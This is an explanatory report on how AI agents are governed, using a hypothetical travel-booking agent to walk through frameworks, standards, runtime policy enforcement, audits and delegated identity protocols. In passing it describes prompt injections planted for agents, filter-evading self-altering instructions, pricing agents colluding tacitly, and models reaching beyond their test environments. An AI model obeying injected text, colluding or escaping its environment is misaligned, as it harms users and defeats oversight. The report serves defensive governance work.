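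In August, after an incident in which an agent took unexpected actions, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended the advice to individuals, recommending that they use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and avoid giving them broad access. The Lisbon agent has an inbox, a calendar and a payment card, so on a plain reading it goes against this advice. IMDA would probably allow it, with a spending cap and an approval step before payment. The two frameworks list similar controls but differ on whether those controls are good enough yet for an agent with access to sensitive accounts.

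Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published an *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February. They argue that model-centred approaches are inadequate for systems that make decisions and pursue sub-goals independently, according to *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (PPC Land, 2026). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) takes two ideas from the profile. The first is that an agent's software should trust no other party by default, and should authenticate and check every request for access. The second is that malicious instructions could alter themselves as they pass from agent to agent, as some computer viruses do, and so evade filters that look for known wording.

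The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, takes a different approach to responsibility. Its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), written by a group led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends dividing responsibility according to who actually controls the models, interfaces, permissions and applications, and who has the information and ability to respond. IMDA starts with the deployer and has it negotiate with its suppliers. If an unannounced model update caused the Lisbon agent to spend carelessly, the travel company would be responsible first under IMDA's approach, while the conference's principle would place more of the responsibility on the laboratory.

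### Oversight in proportion to autonomy and harm

Most of these frameworks share a rule that oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and the harm it could do, but they use it to make different decisions.

| Who applies it | What they look at | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Severity and likelihood of harm in a particular use | Which actions need approval, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable |
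| Australian Signals Directorate | Whether the task is low-risk, and how threats are changing | Whether to start, and when to widen the agent's privileges |
| World Internet Conference | How fast harm spreads, and whether it is reversible | Whether to contain it quickly, monitor it over time, or require tests before deployment |
| MSD, a drug company in IMDA's case studies | Five levels of agency, based on permissions, data and human oversight | Which internal reviews an agent must pass |

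The rule is hard to apply literally. If oversight means approvals, then under Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy, a more autonomous agent has less oversight. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

In practice, deployers change the kind of control as the stakes rise. Dayos uses audits for its safest tier and approvals for the middle one, and it keeps the agent away from the most dangerous work. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for its highest levels. It is building software to enforce policy while agents run, and it will not enable those levels until the software is in place. So it might be more accurate to say that greater possible harm calls for firmer limits on what the agent can do, with human attention saved for the few decisions where it helps.

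Firm limits can keep agents from being deployed. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian and other industry representatives, describe a bottleneck in corporate risk departments. Conventional assessors want a full list of what a system will do before they approve it. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent, so many agents never leave the experimental stage, and others are approved only after the company has narrowed them to a fixed procedure. One alternative is to have the agent submit each plan for approval. Another is to treat it like an apprentice, who earns more freedom with a good record. But Reid and colleagues note that an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held answerable for bad work.

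### When agents of several organisations interact

All of this assumes that the deployer can control the system it is assessing. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government in August, examine what happens when it cannot. They sort deployments by the least amount of shared governance that binds any two agents in the system:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent.
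- Under federated governance, several organisations follow common terms, as sellers in an online marketplace do.
- In an open environment, the agents' owners have agreed on nothing.

Handoffs between agents can fail even inside one company. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text, which is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the agents had been required to exchange a form with required fields, the empty fields would have stopped the purchase. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures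 in multi-agent systems.

IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but this helps less than one might expect because models make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A travel company that wants a useful check on its agent should probably use a different model, or a fixed rule where that is enough.

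When another organisation joins, the deployer can no longer fix every problem alone. Two companies may use the same form and still mean different things by "deadline" or "authorised". An agent's authority can also change during a negotiation. Suppose the Lisbon agent spends two days negotiating with a hotel's agent, and the traveller cuts the budget from €900 to €600 during that time. If the Lisbon agent checked its authority only at the start, it may close a deal at €850. The travel company can prevent this by making its agent check again before it commits. But only the marketplace can impose a cooling-off period on both sides, and without one the traveller depends on the hotel's goodwill or a dispute process.

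Some failures in shared markets benefit the deployer. Hotels' pricing agents could each learn that undercutting a rival starts a price war, and settle on high prices without communicating. Older pricing software seems to have done this already. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted algorithmic pricing. Hotels have little reason to look for this in their own agents, so Reid and colleagues propose that the shared rules require monitoring and that the marketplace operator watch prices across all sellers.

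They advise treating every unknown agent in an open environment as a possible attacker. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. A deployer can give its agent few tools and a narrow job. Stability Solutions, another of IMDA's case studies, also has employees vet outsiders' messages before its one public agent receives them. That is feasible for a demonstration, but hardly for a travel company with thousands of customers. The other option is to join voluntary schemes through which agents prove who they act for. Technical standards for these schemes exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials.

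Reid and colleagues write that a deployer enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but their own examples suggest that the choice is only partly the deployer's. A hotel may build a booking assistant for human guests, test it on humans and consider it entirely under its control. Once a guest sends an agent to do the booking, the hotel is dealing with a system it does not fully govern, possibly without knowing it.

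### Whether voluntary guidance changes anything

The main objection to these frameworks is that they are voluntary. The evidence of take-up is encouraging but weak. More than 60 companies commented on Singapore's framework, and the case studies show organisations restricting their agents in the ways IMDA recommends. However, the organisations described their own work, and several of them sell the products they describe. Cyber Sierra reports that its agent cut the time for a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but gives no error rate. None of the fourteen case studies compares the number of incidents before and after a company adopted the controls.

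They also cannot show that the framework caused the good practice. GovTech began its cautious release three months before the framework existed. IMDA describes the document as a collection of emerging best practices, so the companies evidently had some influence on the framework.

Reid and colleagues' consultations offer a better explanation of why companies hold back. Organisations that put agents in front of customers mostly give them narrow jobs and strict limits, because these organisations fear for their reputations or already answer to a regulator. A voluntary framework is useful to such a company even without a penalty, because the company wants to avoid failures and needs to know how.

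The objection is much stronger when someone else is harmed. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails when agents compete for a shared resource, because those that hold back lose to those that do not. They cite simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models sharing a fishery or a pasture usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Agents booking rooms in Lisbon during the conference face a similar problem. If rival agents each hold five refundable rooms while they look for something cheaper, a travel company that limits its agent to one will disappoint its customers, and the guesthouses will still face many late cancellations. A booking platform could solve this by limiting how many rooms each agent can hold.

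Governments could impose such limits too, but few seem ready to. The World Internet Conference assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on its indicator for risk mitigation, permission constraints and control of deployment. The indicator covers frontier AI in general and combines permission constraints with other measures, so it is only a rough guide to how many countries restrict what agents may do.

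## Security, oversight and certification standards

Under Singapore's framework, the travel company should test its agent and limit the agent's tools. A technical standard has to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company did so.

### How standards come about and how they bind

ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies, write their AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. A member proposes a subject and the committee votes whether to take it up. Experts, many of them employed by companies, write a draft, and the national bodies send back comments. A full standard passes its main ballot if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The whole process commonly takes about three years. When a subject is too new for a full standard,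 the committee can publish a technical specification (TS) instead, which needs less agreement and comes up for review sooner.

Other organisations are faster because fewer people have to agree. NIST writes its own guidelines and takes public comments on the drafts. A private company can write a standard by itself and offer certificates for it.

These documents are voluntary unless a contract, a public tender or a law requires them. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system meets a legal requirement if its developer followed a "harmonised" standard covering that requirement. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Developers may use another method, but they must then show that it works. The US law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's voluntary work on agents to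 influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions, so it advised financial institutions to take part early.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives reasons that are as much commercial as protective. It argues that agents are useful only if they can work with outside systems and internal data, and that companies will hold back from using agents they cannot trust or connect.

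The initiative has three pillars:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines and represents the US in international bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for barriers that keep agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source projects, including protocols for agents.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that protocol designers can use and that would let consumers compare products.

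NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity by 2 April, and planned to hold listening sessions from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. Its publications on agents since then have mostly been groundwork. They include two posts on identity, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), and the October incident practices that NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA.

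In November, NIST also released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Two auditors who find the same hidden instruction on a hotel's web page could use the vocabulary to record it under the same name. The draft is meant to inform later standards and contains no requirements.

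### What each standard lets an auditor check

ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers whether something outside an AI system can take control of it. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the controller only has to be external to the system and able to control it in practice. It need not be a person, they explain, because people often cannot see or interpret critical changes inside an AI system in time to intervene. For the Lisbon agent, the controller could be a small program that monitors payments and can freeze the card.

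An auditor could ask the travel company to list the states the agent can be in, show that the program recognises each one, and measure how long it takes to stop the agent. Stopping is probably most awkward halfway through a booking. If the program stops the agent after it has paid for the flight but before it has found a hotel, the traveller may be worse off than if the agent had never started.

ISO/IEC 42105, from 2026, covers human oversight of a system while it operates. Pustozerova and colleagues write that it avoids ambiguous, unverifiable criteria. "The reviewer understands the agent" would be such a criterion. An auditor can verify that a reviewer sees each pending payment and that pressing "stop" blocks it. The two documents are compatible if a program handles urgent stops and a person sets the limits and decides when the agent may resume. However, 42105 is guidance, so an auditor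 can compare a company's practice with it, but it contains no requirements to certify against.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its list of common weaknesses in web applications, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The examples and checks below apply the new list's ten risk categories to the Lisbon agent.

| OWASP category | What it could mean for the trip | What an auditor could check |
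|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text on a web page replaces the traveller's goal | Whether the agent keeps to its task on test pages |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its email tool for something unrelated to the trip | Whether tools reject calls outside the task |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than the traveller gave it | Whether its access rights match its scope |
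| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A supplier delivers a tool that someone has altered | Whether the company records approved tools and versions |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code from an outside source | Whether code runs only in a sealed environment |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information from one trip affects the next | Whether the company can trace and delete stored items |
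| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone alters an offer from the hotel's agent | Whether the agents authenticate each other's messages |
| Cascading failures | One wrong date spreads to the flight, hotel and email | Whether later steps check earlier results |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The traveller approves a purchase because the summary is persuasive | Whether the approval screen takes its facts from the booking itself |
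| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its task | Whether monitoring notices and stops it |

The list helps a tester decide where to look, but it has no pass mark. An auditor who found that six of a thousand test pages diverted the agent would still have to decide whether six was acceptable.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance for agents, wrote AIUC-1, a standard that companies can be certified against. It consists of control objectives, which state what a company's controls must achieve. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites control B006, "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". Other controls have the company limit the agent's access to data, keep one customer's data from reaching another, restrict unsafe tool calls, flag high-risk actions for human review,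 and log what the agent does.

The link with insurance gives the company a reason to want controls that reduce losses, since an insurer pays when they fail. But the company also needs customers, who would prefer a certificate that is easy to get, so the insurance does not fully remove the conflict of interest.

### Stating a control and enforcing it

B006 does not specify how a company should prevent unauthorised actions. An instruction in the agent's prompt and a check in the payment software would both appear to qualify as controls, but only the check would still block an unauthorised payment if the model misread the instruction. A2AS, a security framework that relies largely on such instructions, calls this problem "security reasoning drift".

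Joshi and colleagues want the check to run outside the model every time the agent tries to act. They note that the Five Eyes agencies also recommend checking policy at each call, rather than only when the agent starts.

A control can also weaken after an audit. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial firms, which introduce an agent as a cautious pilot, then gradually relax its confirmation steps and raise its limits. The agent ends up with the authority of a high-risk system while the firm still governs it as a pilot, and an audit done during the pilot would have found nothing wrong. Because the product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy, no team can reconstruct who authorised an action when someone later challenges it.

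### One rule, from objective to policy

If the travel company wants to meet B006 with the rule "no purchase above 500 euros without approval", it first has to decide whether the price includes baggage fees, whether the limit applies to each purchase or to the whole trip, who can approve a purchase, and how long an approval lasts.

The company then writes the rule in a form that software can evaluate. Joshi and colleagues use a deontic policy language, Rei, which can express permissions, prohibitions, obligations (things the agent must do) and dispensations (waivers of an obligation). In simplified notation, the policy might look like this:

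```
Rule 1  PERMIT    agent to pay, if total is 500 EUR or less
Rule 2  PROHIBIT  agent to pay, if total is above 500 EUR
Rule 3  PERMIT    agent to pay, if total is above 500 EUR and
                  traveller approved this seller and this total
        OBLIGE    agent to send traveller the receipt in 1 hour
        WAIVE     the obligation, if seller has already sent it

PRIORITY  Rule 3 overrides Rule 2
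DEFAULT   refuse
```

Rule 1 is necessary because the default is to refuse. Without it, the agent could not buy a €12 train ticket. The priority line is necessary because an approved purchase of €620 matches both Rule 2 and Rule 3, and the line determines which rule applies.

Now the agent tries to buy a €620 flight. In AgenticRei, the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built, the decision has three steps:

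1. **Extract.** Software intercepts the call to the payment tool and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. It also discards any approval from an issuer the policy does not trust.
2. **Evaluate.** A policy engine compares the call with the rules. There is no approval, so Rule 2 applies and the engine returns a prohibition. If the engine crashes, takes too long or finds no matching rule, it refuses.
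3. **Apply.** The software blocks the payment and sends the agent a message explaining which policy it violated.

The agent can then ask the traveller for approval. If the traveller approves, the agent tries again with proof of the approval, Rule 3 overrides Rule 2, and the payment goes through. The software records that the agent must send a receipt and sets a deadline. It cannot make the agent send the receipt, but it alerts someone if the agent misses the deadline.

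For each decision, the software logs the rule that applied, who issued any approvals, and a hash of the policy, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. An auditor can use the hash to check which version of the policy was in force. But the log records the names of attributes without their values, so it would show that the purchase had a price but not that the price was €620. The log also has no built-in way to reveal tampering.

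The paper's example is a bank's payments agent, which needs a treasury officer's approval for high-value transactions and must report some payments to the US Treasury. The travel company would need to tighten the approval condition before copying it, because it checks only who issued the approval, so an approval for one payment could let through a different one. Rule 3 above therefore names the seller and the total.

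The threshold is also a problem because the published policy refers to "high-value" transactions without giving a figure. The extraction software labels each payment before it reaches the engine. If the figure is in that software, an engineer could raise it from €500 to €5,000 without changing the policy or its hash. Joshi and colleagues set out to prevent this kind of silent change, so the policy itself should state the figure.

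Speed does not seem to be an obstacle, since each decision took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on one machine. But the prototype is not yet a product. It only simulates verifying approvals, and Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents.

Even a finished version would have gaps. The engine checks one action at a time, so two purchases of €310 would both pass unless the company also gave it a running total. The extraction step also needs a structured call, such as one to a payment tool with fields for the seller and the amount. If the Lisbon agent books through a browser, the software may record only a click on a button marked "Confirm". The browser problem could be the more serious gap, since browser tools account for much of the recent growth in action tools.

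The company probably does not need a deontic language for this rule alone. Joshi and colleagues accept that common policy engines such as Cedar can express basic permissions and prohibitions, and a few lines of code in the payment tool could do the same. Their case for a deontic language is stronger when permission creates further duties or when rules from several authorities conflict. For example, an employer might forbid business-class tickets, a department might allow them on long flights, and the finance office might want notice of each one. Writing and maintaining these policies takes knowledge of both governance and formal logic, and a travel company is unlikely to employ anyone with both.

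### What developers disclose

An auditor hired by the travel company can read its policies and logs. Everyone else depends on what developers publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, examined this information for 30 products. It used public documents and correspondence with the developers to fill in 45 fields for each product, covering its design, abilities, autonomy, interactions with other systems, and safety.

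Developers published much more about what their agents can do than about whether they are safe. Staufer and colleagues found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They classed 13 agents as operating at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute because it doesn't cover the tools and permissions that let the Lisbon agent spend money.

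Many websites post a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Citing the Index, Kadaboina (2026) reports in *Anumati* that the developers of six of the 30 agents explicitly said that their crawlers respect the file, while 16 made no clear statement. Kadaboina treats this as evidence that agents ignore even basic requests to stay away, but a developer can respect the file without saying so. Because so many developers make no clear statement, a guesthouse owner who wants to keep agents off a booking page usually cannot find out in advance whether they will comply.

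### Audits under the White House Accord

Six companies have promised to let outsiders examine some of what they do not publish. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document has four layers:

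- Controls within the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer is the most relevant to agents because companies are supposed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments.

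The Accord had no dates until early December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own to watch over model safety | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
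| A published plan, with dates, for its technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by the board's independent committee (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

There is no set date for the auditors to finish. The last commitment is also weaker than the others, because the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

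The order of the dates is also a problem, because each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and those standards are internal. An auditor could therefore be checking whether a company follows rules it wrote itself, with no way to compare it with the other five. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which would help, but the December commitments set no deadline for those standards.

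The Accord also does not settle who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Desai runs an assessment firm that sells this service, and stricter rules would presumably help established firms like hers. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, is open about that interest. It says a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from competitors who do less work for less money. The argument holds up despite that interest, because a laboratory that chooses and pays its own auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Financial auditing has licensing and independence rules partly for this reason.

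The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and the text leaves open whether governments should eventually turn its measures into law. The Accord also applies only to companies that train and deploy frontier models. An audit of the laboratory might show that its model rarely breaks into other systems, but it would not cover the €500 limit in the travel company's payment tool.

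### Early standards or late ones

Auditors need standards to check against, which is a reason to write them soon. But methods for testing AI are changing quickly, and Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing even faster.

NIST's password guidance shows how a standard can go wrong. In the early 2000s, it encouraged organisations to require special characters and regular changes. Users responded with predictable passwords, such as a season followed by the year and an exclamation mark. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but some organisations still enforce the old rules. A standard that required human approval for every action by an agent might turn out just as badly, because it would produce the inattentive reviewers that IMDA now advises deployers to watch for. TS 8200 is already somewhat dated. Pustozerova and colleagues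 note that it takes its definition of an agent from a 2022 standard, which predates most agents built on language models.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Kadaboina points out that MCP has no standard way to alert an agent when a service changes its terms of use. Kadaboina's proposed remedy is an extension that leaves the core protocol unchanged, so it can still be added late, but the owners of thousands of existing MCP servers would each have to adopt it.

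Regulators may also leave a gap while they wait for standards. In April 2026, three US bank regulators used a footnote to exclude generative and agentic AI from their joint guidance on model risk, but still held each bank responsible for governing it. Each bank therefore has to develop its own standard. Large banks can do this, and they can also send staff to NIST's meetings to influence the eventual text, as Pillsbury recommends, but small businesses such as Lisbon guesthouses are unlikely to attend.

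When to set a standard seems to depend on what it specifies. A shared vocabulary for attacks, a common log format and a rule that payment limits must be enforced outside the model would remain useful even if next year's agents worked quite differently. Test scores, acceptable failure rates and the number of approvals are much more likely to become outdated, so standards bodies could leave them out at first or give them an expiry date.

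Another answer is to revise standards often. The company behind AIUC-1 updates its standard every quarter, which keeps the controls current, but a hotel chain comparing two suppliers would have to check which edition each had passed. Frequent revision also fits poorly with the EU's system, in which the legal benefit attaches to the particular edition that the Commission has listed.

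## How an agent proves who it acts for

The travel company can check its own agent's payments because it built both the agent and the payment tool. The airline that receives the booking built neither, so it has to establish which agent sent the request, for which customer, and what that customer has allowed the agent to do. Security engineers call the first two questions authentication and the third authorisation. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) suggests that the most compelling reason to identify an agent may be to help settle who is liable if something goes wrong, for instance when the agent exceeds a travel budget.

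### Passwords and keys

The quickest way to let an agent book a flight is to give it the traveller's airline password. The airline's records then show only a login by the traveller, so the airline cannot tell that an agent was involved, or whether the agent is acting for the traveller or for a thief who has the same password. The password also gives access to the whole account, so an agent that needs to buy one ticket could spend the traveller's air miles or cancel a family holiday. To cut the agent off, the traveller has to change the password.

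Even so, Fisher writes that people have quickly got into the habit of giving agents their personal and work credentials. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from AI agent activity.

Developers often use API keys instead of passwords. An API key is a long string that a program presents to a service. Keys are little better than passwords, because a key usually gives anyone who copies it access to the whole service, and Fisher notes that keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs on the user's own computer, under the user's account, can be mistaken for the user even if the user never gives it a password, because its commands look like the user's.

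Passwords remain popular because they work almost everywhere. A small hotel chain, for example, may offer access only through a customer login. Fisher concludes that the secure method will also have to be easy for consumers to use.

### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read a user's calendar. It lets a person give one program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published OAuth 2.0 in 2012. It has since been drafting version 2.1, which brings later security fixes into one text. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, lets a service confirm who logged in.

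If the airline supports OAuth, the Lisbon agent gets access like this:

1. The travel company registers its agent with the airline and receives an identifier for it.
2. The agent opens the airline's own login page in the traveller's browser and lists the permissions it wants. It also sends a hash of a random secret that it has just generated.
3. The traveller logs in, reads the list ("search fares, book flights") and approves it. The agent never sees the password.
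4. The airline's login server sends the agent a code that works once. The agent returns the code with the original secret, and the server checks the secret against the hash. A thief who intercepted the code would not have the secret.
5. The server gives the agent an access token, which the agent attaches to each request.

A token is often a short signed record. The one for the flight might contain these fields:

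| Field | Content | What the booking service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The airline's login server | The server's digital signature is genuine |
| Subject | The traveller's account | The booking belongs to this account |
| Actor | The travel company's agent | The airline accepts requests from this agent |
| Audience | The airline's booking service | The token is for this service and no other |
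| Scope | Search fares, book flights | The request falls within these permissions |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after issue | The time has not passed |

The actor field is optional, and without it the airline may be unable to tell the agent from the traveller. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, warns that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. The paper calls this impersonation. Under true delegation, the record shows both the traveller who gave the authority and the agent that used it.

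The booking service can quickly verify the signature by itself, but that check doesn't show whether the traveller withdrew access five minutes ago. The service could check every token with the login server. More commonly, the login server issues short-lived tokens, along with a longer-lived refresh token that the agent exchanges for new ones. When the traveller presses "remove access", the server stops accepting the refresh token. The agent can then continue only until its current token expires, which in this example takes at most 30 minutes.

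Tokens can also be stolen, and anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a private key that the agent keeps and must use to sign each request. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

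The permission to "book flights" is still much broader than what the traveller wanted. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the agent ask for something as specific as "one return flight to Lisbon, up to €500". But the airline has to support such requests, and a seller that reads the token learns how much the traveller is willing to pay. It would be safer for the bank or the payment tool to enforce the limit, since neither sets the fare. This also suits the €900 budget for the whole trip, because the airline cannot see what the agent spends on a hotel.

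OAuth fits agents less well than the apps it was designed for. The developer of a calendar app knows which permissions the app will need and can request them once. But the Lisbon agent may unexpectedly need access to the traveller's railway account halfway through its task. The travel company can request broad access at the start, which defeats the purpose of limits, or let the agent request more access later. For later requests, South recommends a standard called CIBA, which lets an agent send a request to the user's phone and continue other work while it waits.

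### Handing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the Lisbon agent starts a sub-agent to find and book the hotel. If it simply passes on its own token, the sub-agent can also read the inbox and buy flights. With an OAuth extension called token exchange, the Lisbon agent can instead present its token to the server that issued it and request a weaker one. Here is how a travel company that issues tokens for its own tools might divide the authority:

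| Holder | Permitted actions | Money | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon agent | Read the inbox and calendar, book travel | €900 | 2 days |
| Hotel sub-agent | Search hotels, book one room | €400 | 2 hours |
| Review reader, started by the hotel sub-agent | Read public web pages | None | 10 minutes |

Authority should never grow from one row to the next. If $A_n$ is the set of actions open to the agent at step $n$, the server should issue the next token only if $A_{n+1} \subseteq A_n$ and neither the spending limit nor the lifetime increases. The review reader is the agent most likely to encounter a prompt injection, and it is not allowed to spend money. The text it returns could still mislead the hotel sub-agent, which can spend money.

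For spending limits, the server also needs to keep a running total, as with the €500 purchase rule. Otherwise the Lisbon agent could start five hotel sub-agents with €400 each, and every token would pass the test even though the sub-agents could spend €2,000 together.

The hotel sub-agent's token still has the traveller as its subject. It lists the sub-agent as the actor and, inside the actor field, the Lisbon agent as the previous actor, so an investigator can follow the chain. Token exchange allows authority to be narrowed at each step, but whether this happens depends on the server's policy. South lists the lack of clear mechanisms for narrowing authority along a chain as one of the main unsolved problems. Fisher points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry a request's context along the chain and ensure that authority shrinks.

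This is easiest inside one company, where every tool trusts the same login server. A guesthouse's booking system has no reason to trust a token from the travel company's server. Joshi and colleagues note that OAuth and OpenID Connect can establish who an agent is and whom it acts for, but do not by themselves express whose credentials a service should trust for a given action. The guesthouse would have to decide that for every travel company whose agents it wanted to accept.

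Revocation also has to apply to every agent further down the chain. If the traveller cancels the trip, the hotel sub-agent should lose its authority. South recommends that companies delete an agent's identity as they would a departing employee's account, and that the deletion reach every connected system. A company can do this for its own systems if it keeps a complete list of them, but when agents from several companies pass work to each other, probably nobody has a complete list.

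It is also somewhat unclear what an identifier should refer to. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, discussed how loosely OAuth's client identifiers distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If a single copy of the Lisbon agent began reserving unneeded rooms, a guesthouse that could identify only the software would have to block every customer of the travel company to stop it.

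### What the connection protocols leave open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) originally had no authentication but now uses OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the current version, dated 28 July 2026, as the fifth and reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's software kits a month. The new version brings authorisation closer to the way companies already run OAuth and OpenID Connect, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when it released the draft. Anthropic created MCP and in December 2025 handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

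MCP's authorisation rules cover the connection between the agent and the MCP server. In October 2025, South found that they did not standardise how the server logs in to the service behind it, so developers often wrote their own solutions. For example, a small software firm might run an MCP server for three airlines and use one key for all its customers. Even if the agent presents a limited token to the server, the airlines see only the firm's key. They cannot tell one traveller from another, and they depend on the firm to enforce each traveller's limits.

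If every airline had to approve each agent's registration in advance, a large travel company would manage, but a developer working alone might never get a reply. MCP initially let any program register itself automatically. South calls this a critical security flaw, because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable person or company. One proposed alternative uses a web address as the agent's identifier. The developer publishes a description of the agent at that address, and the airline fetches it when the agent first connects. Web addresses are cheap, so this requirement keeps out few small developers, but fraudsters can afford them too.

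Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both A2A and MCP. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026).

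Under A2A, a hotel's agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Version 1.0 added signed cards, so the Lisbon agent can check that the card comes from the hotel and that nobody has altered it. The signature cannot show that the description is accurate. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A also does not cover what the receiving agent does inside its own process. If the hotel's agent forwards the traveller's details to a marketing service, the Lisbon agent will not detect it.

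Neither protocol helps much when an agent operates a website through a browser. South warns that such agents bypass the controls that services build into their software interfaces. As a partial remedy, an agent can sign its web requests, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does, and websites can check the signature against a key that its developer publishes. A hotel's website can then confirm which company's agent is visiting, but not who the agent is working for or what it may spend.

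### Signed purchase mandates

A token shows that an agent may use an account, but a bank handling a disputed payment also wants evidence of what the customer agreed to buy. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that evidence. The original version uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the user authorised.

If the traveller is present at the purchase, the airline signs a cart listing the exact flight and price. The traveller checks the cart and signs it too, using a key stored on a phone or computer.

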